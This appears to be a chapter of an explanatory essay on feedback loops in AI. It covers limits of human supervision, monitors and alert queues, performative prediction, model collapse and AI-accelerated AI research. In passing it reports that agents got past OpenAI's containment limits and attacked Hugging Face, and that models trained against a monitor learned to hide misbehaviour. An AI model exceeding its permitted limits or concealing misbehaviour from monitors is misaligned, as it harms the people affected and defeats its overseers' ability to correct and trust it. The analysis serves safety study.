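A supervisor who responds instantly can still fail if he has too few responses. For example, a dial might have four positions, 0 to 3, arranged in a circle so that one step past 3 is 0. A disturbance turns the dial from 0 by some number of steps. An operator sees where it has stopped and turns it further in the same direction, trying to return it to 0. The table shows where the dial ends up.

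| Disturbance | Operator turns 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 steps | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With all four responses, he can always return the dial to 0. If a faulty handle turns the dial by only 0 or 2 steps, he can still return it to 0 after a disturbance of 0 or 2 steps, but after a disturbance of 1 or 3 steps he can only bring it to 1 or 3. Across the possible disturbances, the dial therefore ends in at least two different positions, whatever he does.

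No number appears twice in any column, so each response returns the dial to 0 after only one disturbance. In any game like this, an operator with R responses to D disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. With 1,024 disturbances and 8 responses, at least 128 outcomes remain. To hold the outcome constant, the operator needs a different response for each disturbance. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) called this principle *requisite variety*, where variety means the number of distinguishable possibilities.

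The operator's control also depends on how well he can tell the disturbances apart. If frosted glass over the dial makes 1 and 3 look alike, he has to give the same response to both, and the dial will end in two different places even though his handle works perfectly.

### Does the law rule out supervising a more capable system?

A highly capable AI system can take more kinds of action than its supervisors have responses for. Ashby's law may seem to imply that they cannot regulate it.

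But the law counts only disturbances that need different responses. A thermostat needs only two responses to cope with countless causes of cold, since heat corrects them all. An AI system might write a million different letters, but a supervisor who only wants to keep customers' addresses private needs just two responses, to send a letter or to hold it. Similarly, a person would need a good reply to every line of play to beat a chess program, but can switch it off without knowing any of them.

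A regulator can also get help. Ashby's last chapter is about amplifying regulation, which he explains in his preface becomes possible when regulators form a hierarchy. As a practical example, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack, which it estimated took hours instead of days. At 30 seconds an event, one person would need about 142 hours just to read the log.

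Wiener expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of judgement for a long time, though that level would keep rising. That suggests a hierarchy in which machines handle the details and people judge the overall policy. But he noted that judging at each higher level requires studying a much longer record. People who move up the hierarchy will therefore make fewer decisions but will usually take longer to notice that a policy is failing.

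The other way to satisfy the law is to restrict what the machine can do, which removes rows from the table. If an AI system can only read documents and draft replies, its supervisors don't need a way to respond to a payment to the wrong person, because the system can't make payments.

These replies show that the inference is invalid, but they leave open whether supervision works in a given case, because each depends on a condition that may fail. The supervisor's two responses are enough only if something sorts the letters correctly. An address can appear in a photograph, in code, or as directions from the station, so the sorter has to handle the variety the supervisor no longer sees. A restriction helps only if it holds, and in both 2026 cases agents got past limits that OpenAI expected to contain them. The table for a restricted machine may have rows its designers have not counted, and a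 more capable system is likely to find more of them.

### Shortening the delay or slowing the machine

The obvious remedy is to detect problems sooner. After the July attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI's strategy chief told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had added real-time monitoring of models in training. In The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, the company credits its new measures with letting it report another incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. That is much shorter than the 83 days between the Medicare access and the first email, but it is a single case, and the 48 hours may be counted from discovery rather than from the incident itself.

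Faster detection can move the delay to the next stage. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, of which 10 are harmful. An alarm catches 9 of these and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand, so it produces about 1,009 alerts a day. If each takes half an hour to investigate, the company needs about 63 people working eight-hour days. With only 50, the backlog grows by about 209 alerts a day, and after a month a new alert waits nearly eight days for someone to look at it. Raising the alarm's threshold would shorten the queue, but the alarm would miss more harmful tasks.

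Clear rules for responding can help people decide faster. OpenAI plans to specify which behaviours staff must report upwards, by severity, and who may pause or end a run. Such a rule might have changed the outcome of the June alert. It works best for behaviour that someone has thought to list, and Wiener made the same objection to failsafe devices. OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, so they will hear sooner, but some early reports will be wrong.

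Another approach is to slow the machine down where its actions matter most. If the shop held every refund for 14 hours, its staff could respond within 13.1 hours and stop the false ones before any money left. Pauses in AI development use the same idea on a larger scale. But honest customers would also have to wait, and the hold achieves nothing if nobody checks the refunds during it.

Making actions reversible avoids some of this problem. A deleted file can stay in a recycling bin for a month, so a supervisor who notices after a week can restore it. But some effects can't be reversed. Hugging Face could cancel its stolen credentials and rebuild its machines, but it couldn't make anyone forget what they had read. An action may also be reversible only for a while. A false refund, for example, has to be recovered before the customer spends it. The time available to reverse an action has to be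 longer than the supervisor's total delay.

Automated monitors can respond at the machine's own speed. In Fermi's reactor, the safety rods dropped automatically when the neutron intensity passed a limit, while a person made the slow adjustments by hand. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the recorded runs from the July incident and reported that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but the test used runs already known to be harmful, so it does not show how many harmless runs the system would also flag. Agents running under the monitor might also have behaved differently.

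A monitor may also refuse to analyse an attack. When Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models for this, the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers and advised others to have one ready before they need it. Developers also have to keep a monitor's verdict out of the training reward, or the monitored model may learn to hide its misbehaviour, as happened in OpenAI's experiment with written reasoning.

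People still have to choose what the monitor looks for and check whether it finds it. They are back in the position of the householder with the thermostat, and can work slowly as long as the monitor's weaknesses also change slowly. A monthly audit may be enough if the agents behave in much the same way for a year, but if a new version arrives every three weeks, the auditors may still be studying how the monitor performs on one version when the next is already in use.

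## Models that change the data they learn from

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that "an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market". If a respected analyst reports that a share is too cheap, people buy it, and the price she was studying rises.

Friends of Wiener hoped that the methods of natural science would soon work as well on society as they had on the material world. He replied that precise science had succeeded where observers barely affect what they observe. Astronomers are too small to move the stars. Physicists do disturb single particles, but they mostly measure averages over enormous numbers of them. An anthropologist is on the same scale as the people she studies, and Wiener doubted that any community was quite the same after an anthropologist's visit. Missionaries had written down languages they misunderstood and so turned their own mistakes into rules.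 Social scientists also had only short runs of data and could not rule out having created part of what they saw. He concluded that their results would never be accurate to more than a few decimal places.

The same difficulty arises each time developers retrain a model that guides decisions. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default, and charges the risky ones more interest. The higher payments push some of them into default, and those defaults go into the records that train the next model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. The model's output changes the right answers, which are a fixed reference in ordinary training.

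### When retraining settles

Suppose 10 per cent of the bank's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds ε points to the actual default rate. If the bank sets each year's prediction to the default rate it has just seen, then

next prediction = 10 + ε × last prediction.

With ε = 0.5, the predictions go 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and settle at 20. This limit is 10/(1 − ε), from the same sum that gave the village's total spending. With ε = 1.2, the predictions go 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and keep rising until nearly everyone defaults or the bank stops lending.

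A prediction can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. When a traffic service forecasts a long delay, drivers choose another road. Suppose the actual delay in minutes is 22 − 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 10 would be correct, but if the service starts at 11 and always repeats the last delay it saw, its forecasts go 11, 8.8, 11.4, 8.3, 12.1, with growing swings. It can stop this by moving only halfway towards the observed delay each time, which gives 11, 9.9, 10.01. For the bank at ε = 1.2, smaller steps would only slow the divergence of its predictions.

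Real models have many parameters and learn from many kinds of data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, ignoring its sign. If the parameters of two models differ by 1, the data that result from using them differ by at most ε. The difference between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points must move to turn one set into the other. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change, and γ is the least curvature the loss has in any direction.

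If the parameters change by 1, the data move by up to ε, which changes the slope of the loss at its old minimum by up to εβ. The slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance, so the new minimum is at most εβ/γ from the old one. This ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain, and the condition keeps it below 1. The bank's loss is half the squared error, so β and γ are both 1 and ε must be below 1. If β were five times γ, the guarantee would hold only for ε below 0.2.

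The condition is sufficient, so a loop that breaks it may still settle. But Perdomo and colleagues found that dropping any one of their assumptions allows cases where retraining never settles. In one such case, the loss is a straight slope with no curvature, so γ is 0. The best model is then always at one end of the permitted range, and retraining moves the model back and forth between the ends forever, however weakly the model affects the data.

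Two of the theory's assumptions are doubtful in practice. The first is that the loss is shaped like a simple bowl, which is not true of neural networks, although *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by making the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. The second is that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before it. But a borrower bankrupted by last year's interest rate does not recover when the bank returns to an earlier model, so that model may now produce different data.

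### A stable prediction can still be a bad one

When the bank predicts that 20 per cent of borrowers will default and 20 per cent do, its records show no mistake, even though its own interest rates caused half of those defaults. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss of all models when each is measured on the data it produces.

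The stable and optimal settings can differ, as their example of a biased coin shows. In half the tosses, the chance of heads is ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and θ is the model's setting, and the model predicts ½ + θ. In the other half, the signs are reversed. The stable setting is θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads in the first half, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent, but heads comes up only 77 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A model that predicts a person's behaviour could likewise score better by making the person more predictable.

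Sometimes no stable prediction exists. Suppose every driver avoids a road if the forecast chance of a jam is at least a half, and every driver takes it otherwise. A forecast of 1 leaves the road empty and a forecast of 0 jams it, so retraining alternates between them. Forecasting exactly a half gives the lowest loss, but that forecast is still off by a half every day.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small. The bank cannot learn the size of ε from its usual records. If it always predicts 20 per cent and 20 per cent always default, ε could be 0.5, or it could be 0 and 20 per cent would default whatever the bank predicted. Adaptive controllers have the same problem when their inputs do not vary. The bank could estimate ε by charging a random group of borrowers as if it had predicted 12 per cent. If ε is 0.5, 16 per cent of them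 will default, and if it is 0, 20 per cent will.

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they simulated how applicants would alter their details to get a better score and did not run a trial of this kind. The simulation can show whether retraining settles for a given ε, but not what ε is among real borrowers.

### Recommendations

Perdomo and colleagues also mention that recommendations shape preferences and so affect what people consume. But a recommender can produce misleading data even if it changes nobody's taste. Suppose two films are equally appealing, and a site puts whichever has more clicks at the top of the page, where it gets three clicks for every one the other gets. If the first film happens to lead by 11 clicks to 10, the next hundred clicks bring the totals to 86 and 35. Judging by the site's data, people now seem to prefer the first film by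 more than two to one. The result depends on a trivial early difference, as in Maruyama's example of the city.

Recommendations can also change a person's taste, and the strength of that effect determines whether it can spiral. Suppose that when horror films make up 10 percentage points more of someone's recommendations, their share of what he would choose for himself rises by 1 point. If the recommender keeps adjusting to match his taste, an initial shift of 10 points grows to about 11.1. If his taste moved by 5 points instead of 1, the shift would grow to 20. Runaway growth would require his taste to move at least one point for each point of change in the recommendations, so recommendations could change people's tastes noticeably without causing it.

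Total clicks cannot separate the effect of a film's position from changes in visitors' taste. A site could measure each film's appeal apart from its position by showing films in random order to some visitors. To measure changes in taste, it would need to vary its recommendations at random for weeks and then compare what people choose when it recommends nothing.

### Training on a model's own output

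A language model can affect its successors more directly, because people publish its output on the web, where developers collect text to train new models.

In the simplest version of this loop, a program draws n numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), fits a new bell curve to them, draws n numbers from the new curve, and so on. Fitting by *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable, sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This is never larger than the average squared distance from the true mean, and on average it makes the new variance 1 − 1/n times the old one. With n = 100, each round keeps 99 per cent of the expected variance, and after 100 rounds about 37 per cent remains.

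Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance in any single run still goes to zero with probability 1. Suppose each round multiplies the variance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall leave 0.75 of the original variance. A few runs with enormous variance keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 rounds with the correction, and about 13 per cent under maximum likelihood. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run is what matters for large language models, since nobody can afford to train many chains and take the average.

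Rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in a thousand words of a text, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A model that copies the frequencies in that sample gives the word a probability of zero, and the word cannot reappear in later generations. If the process continues long enough, only one word will be left.

Shumailov and colleagues call this degeneration *model collapse* and looked for it in a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained the model on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations for every passage, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated this up to a ninth generation. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no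 original data, it rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also saw a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly, though those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data.

Shumailov and colleagues generated the text by searching for the most likely continuations, which probably removed unusual wording faster than ordinary random sampling would have. The later models had still learned part of the task, since their perplexity stayed well below 115. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs concern an unlimited number of generations and that complete collapse may not occur within a few.

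### Why keeping the original data helps

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most earlier studies had thrown away the old data at each round. On the web, new text accumulates alongside the old. They compared the two cases for linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy data. If E is the average squared error after the first round, replacing the data gives an error of nE after n rounds, whereas accumulating them gives

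E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E.

The difference comes from the weight of each new batch. With replacement, every round adds its full sampling error to the errors already there, and nothing corrects them. With accumulation, the batch from round i is 1/i of the data, so its error moves the model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The middle column below shows a third case, in which new synthetic data replace all the earlier data each round, but the dataset grows as fast as under accumulation.

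| Round | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

By round 100 the original data make up only 1 per cent of the accumulated set, yet the error has almost stopped growing. It does not shrink, because the synthetic data contain no new information about the truth. Fresh real data at each round would add some. If a tenth of every training set is fresh real data and the rest comes from the last model, nine tenths of each error carries over to the next round. The average squared error levels off at about 5.3 times the amount one round adds.

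Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on simple children's stories. The models' loss rose with each round when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Accumulation also kept the error roughly constant for a model of molecular shapes, but it only slowed the decline in quality for a model that generated faces. The later faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. So the bound for linear regression is only a guide to how other models will behave.

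### Realistic mixtures

Researchers do not agree on what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) identifies eight definitions, some of which conflict, and argues that warnings of catastrophe rest on a misreading of the evidence. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several of the eight, including vanishing variance and an error that grows without limit. The bell curve fitted by maximum likelihood meets only the first of these two definitions. Its variance vanishes, but its centre ends up, on average, only about one original standard deviation from where it began.

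The largest test at realistic scale, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), covers a single round of training on synthetic text. It used more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Earlier work had suggested that even 1 per cent of synthetic text could cause collapse, but in this test the best share was usually around 30 per cent.

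Textbook chapters that a model wrote from a few keywords were less useful than rephrased pages. Models trained only on these chapters, or on a mix that was two thirds textbook, had a notably higher loss. Models trained on a mix that was one third textbook did better than those trained on plain web text, but only after about 20 billion tokens. A likely reason is that a rephrased page still contains what its human author knew, while a chapter written from keywords depends mostly on what the generating model had already learned.

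*It's All Training* (2026) goes further by training only on synthetic text, derived mainly from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with about 600 million parameters trained on this text scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than two models of the same design, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents. When the researchers gave a single large model rotating instructions, its questions collapsed into a narrow range of phrasings, so they drew the type, difficulty and style of each question at random to keep the questions varied. The experiment also covers only one generation of training, and the models that wrote the text had learned from a larger model, so information still came in from outside.

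There is less evidence about repeated rounds at this scale. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models maintained their performance over one to three rounds with 10 to 20 per cent synthetic data, and that collapse begins somewhere between those conditions and the purely synthetic training that Shumailov and colleagues studied. The measured harm is thus much smaller than the most pessimistic theory suggests, but a loss of 1 per cent of variety in each round would be hard to detect after three rounds.

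The source of the synthetic data also matters when models learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources. But if two models learn only from each other, their errors grow, and in a wide range of cases the errors of any model that learns from them grow too. Mixing in a fixed share of real data may not protect such a model, because the errors in the rest of its data keep growing.

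### Filters

Before training on a model's output, developers usually have people or another model reject the bad samples. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output 40 times. Without a filter its digits degenerated, but a filter added enough information to make them about as sharp as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

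For linear regression, Yi and colleagues proved that this process takes the model to the answer the filter favours, even if that answer is wrong. The thermostat under the lamp likewise settles at a temperature determined by its faulty sensor. A stricter filter changes how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up. Suppose the true average height in a population is 170 centimetres, the model starts at 165, and the filter favours samples around 172. If each round closes 30 per cent of the gap to 172, the model's error falls from 5 centimetres to about 0.3 after four rounds, then rises towards 2. A developer who stopped testing after the fourth round would think the filter had worked.

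A filter can also be too narrow. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), organisations with little data often judge synthetic samples against their own partial records, which removes the variety that repeated training needs. For instance, a hospital with few elderly patients might reject realistic synthetic records of such patients because they look unusual.

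*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the existing remedies assume a developer who controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels showing which samples are correct. Someone collecting anonymous pages from the web may have none of these advantages.

### Output that returns during use

A language model's output can also affect it without retraining. The model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If it gets a date wrong in the first paragraph of a report, it may build later paragraphs on that date. As with the village's spending, the total number of mistakes stays limited if each one leads on average to fewer than one more.

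Repetition may be partly a loop of this kind, since a phrase already on the page can make the same phrase more likely to come next. Shumailov and colleagues note that nearly all text-generating models have shown the problem, and the list of jackrabbits is an example. To check whether repetition was causing the collapse, they penalised repeated phrases. This did not fix the loop between generations. The models chose less suitable words, and perplexity in later generations doubled compared with the original.

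Starting a new conversation clears such mistakes, because the model's parameters have not changed. This doesn't work if an agent has saved the wrong date in a file it reads every morning, or published it on a page it later finds in a search. The page may also end up in the next model's training data, which connects this fast loop to the slow one.

A test made of separate questions cannot detect feedback during use, because the model never receives its own output as input. An evaluator could instead run the same long task twice, giving the model its own earlier work at each step in the first run and a corrected version of that work in the second. If mistakes accumulate only in the first run, feedback is causing them, and the difference between the runs gives an estimate of the loop gain.

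## AI systems that help to build AI systems

A language model can also affect its successors when a company uses it to write training code, plan experiments and analyse results. An improvement in the model may then speed up the next improvement.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme form of this loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

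In addition to the definition, Good's argument needs the premise that design speed grows faster than the work each new improvement takes. Suppose each machine designs 10 per cent faster than the one before. If each improvement takes 20 per cent more work than the last, each step takes about 9 per cent longer than the previous one, and progress slows down. If each improvement takes only 5 per cent more work, each step takes about 5 per cent less time, and progress speeds up.

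People often call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, but they disagree about what the term covers. Some apply it to any feedback from models to the making of models, and others only to a process that runs without people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), nine economists instead ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up even if outside inputs such as researchers and training compute stay the same. (*Compute* means computing power.)

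### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same result takes half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

A′ = R^λ · A^(1−β).

Here R is the research input, λ is the return to it, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only 2^0.7, or about 1.62, perhaps because some of them duplicate one another's work. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of R^λ/A^β. If β is 0.5 and the team stays the same size, the software's growth rate falls by a factor of 1.41 each time A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to maintain a steady rate of progress.

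Now suppose AI systems do the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^(λ − β).

With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies research output by 1.62 and makes the problems 1.41 times as hard. The next doubling therefore takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If β is 0.9 instead, it takes about 1.15 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

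| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together | First twenty together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 70 months | 87 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months | 240 months |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 242 months | 1,211 months |

In the top row, the doubling times add up in the same way as the village's spending, to 12/(1 − 0.87), or about 93 months. In the model, infinitely many doublings therefore take less than eight years. Twenty doublings would make the software about a million times as efficient, so some limit missing from the equation would have to take effect.

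In Good's explosion, each doubling must take less time than the last. The howling microphone doesn't meet this condition, because a sound that grows by a tenth on each trip round the loop doubles at regular intervals, like the software in the middle row.

### What can limit the loop

In the model, research input grows in proportion to A. If it grew only with the square root of A, the exponent would be λ/2 − β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent is −0.15, and each doubling of A would take 11 per cent longer than the last. A shortage of anything else that research needs can have this effect.

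One such shortage is of people to check the work. Suppose a change to a training program takes ten days: six to write the code, three to test it and one to review it. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the change takes 4.6 days. Even if coding were instant, the change would still take four days, so the work could never be more than 2.5 times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports the same effect at Anthropic, whose model Claude now writes so much code that human review has become the constraint.

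AI systems that do research need compute both to run and to test their ideas in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. A thousand AI systems doing research would have to share the chips available for experiments, and would need more chips to run on. One attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments was inconclusive.

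Some improvements in software may also help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability is its training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and A, where A is the level of its software. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing.

The time it takes to build a new model limits how quickly improvements can feed back into research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for this loop as the gain in research productivity that reaches the next model (λ) divided by the rate at which problems get harder (β). Small gains amplify themselves if this number is above 1. In the example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, it is 1.4. If improvements take six months to return in a usable model, a company's small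 head start then needs at least a year to double, however much research the company does in the meantime. If they take three months, the minimum is about six months.

The gains may also run out. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. In Burtsev's model, a self-amplifying period ends as the problems get harder, though a new method can start another. His simulations, which use invented settings, show that such a period could still speed up progress a great deal. Without feedback, AI takes 72 years to get from one chosen level of capability to a higher one. Strong feedback reduces this to less than six months, and even feedback too weak to become self-amplifying reduces it to 53 years.

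A fast loop might also improve only some abilities. AI systems can speed up training code by trial and error, because a test shows at once whether a change worked. They can't judge a business plan or a medical treatment as quickly. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI can learn to solve problems across many fields only through slow and expensive work in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think a narrow acceleration, in easily checked tasks such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

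Better models bring in more revenue, which can ease some of these limits by paying for more chips and data. But this second loop is slower, since power stations and data centres take years to build.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from 0 to 5 developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* (2026), at level 3 the AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works alone. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Over 90 per cent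 of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and Claude helped to produce them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If Claude always overrates itself by the same amount, the rise since February is more reliable than the 26 per cent figure, but the rise is also doubtful if newer versions overrate themselves by more.

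Even an accurate index would not show how fast research is going. In the ten-day example, AI might lead all the coding but save only an hour, because a person has to explain the task and correct the result. In another company, AI might lead none of the work yet halve the time each person needs. The first company would score higher on the index, but the second would get its results sooner. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes separate measures for the extent of automation and for its effects on progress and oversight. METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, saying that it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

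Willison describes a chart published by OpenAI in which its median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This is good evidence that researchers find the systems useful, or at least that OpenAI will pay for them, but spending doesn't measure the research that results.

### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The line count would also rise eightfold if an AI system wrote 80 lines where a person would have written 10. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

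Asking researchers how much AI helps them also has problems. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about 4 times as productive. But an influential 2025 study found that AI had reduced engineers' productivity. METR wrote that the survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

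Cunningham and colleagues used such figures for a rough estimate of the loop's strength. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and multiplied three numbers:

- *The return to research.* Research effort and software efficiency had both been roughly tripling each year, so they set this to 1.
- *The effect of software on capability.* When efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), the index rises by about 6.5 points.
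- *The effect of capability on research.* This is the fractional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index.

For acceleration to sustain itself, the product must be above 1, so each point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, each of the 16 points has added about 9 per cent, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The product is then about 0.56. A loop with this gain, g, would eventually multiply the effect of outside inputs by 1/(1 − g), or about 2.3, but it couldn't keep accelerating by itself.

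Different inputs can reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only the human part of research. If people account for a third of the research input, multiplying their productivity by four raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3 per cent a point. But they also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. The return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, which is below their 9 per cent. Productivity may also have grown faster recently than the average shows. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, each of them would have added 19 per cent.

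The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold, and even weaker evidence that it will stay below it. Cunningham and colleagues say that the loop appears to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that the effect of capability on the rate of software progress is the most uncertain part of the model, and that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

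The index gives more direct evidence about progress. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that Epoch AI believes the index began rising faster in early 2024, and estimates that the rate went from about 8 points a year to about 15. The change came a year before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so AI-led research is an unlikely cause. Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

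The loop could be strong even if the index has kept to the same trend since 2024. Models released in September depend on research from months earlier, when Claude led much less of it. The trend could also be steady because the problems are getting harder and AI's help is making up for that. Burtsev adds that a loop just above the threshold looks like ordinary progress at first, and that more chips and people may produce fast progress without any self-amplification.

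Access to a company's internal records may not settle the matter either. The latest attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

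### Slowing the loop

In Burtsev's basic model, cutting a company's research budget slows progress but doesn't change whether the loop amplifies itself, because the gains and the harder problems both arrive more slowly. To weaken the loop, the company has to reduce how much of each gain reaches the next model. For instance, it could require people to approve every change an AI system proposes to the training process. If only 60 per cent of the gain got through, a reproduction number of 1.4 would fall to 0.84.

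A pause gives people time to act, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor, but the loop stays as strong as before unless they use that time to change something. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In the model with λ − β = 0.2, a two-week pause delays every later doubling by two weeks. That may be enough time to install a monitor or close a security gap, but probably not to work out how to supervise a new kind of system.

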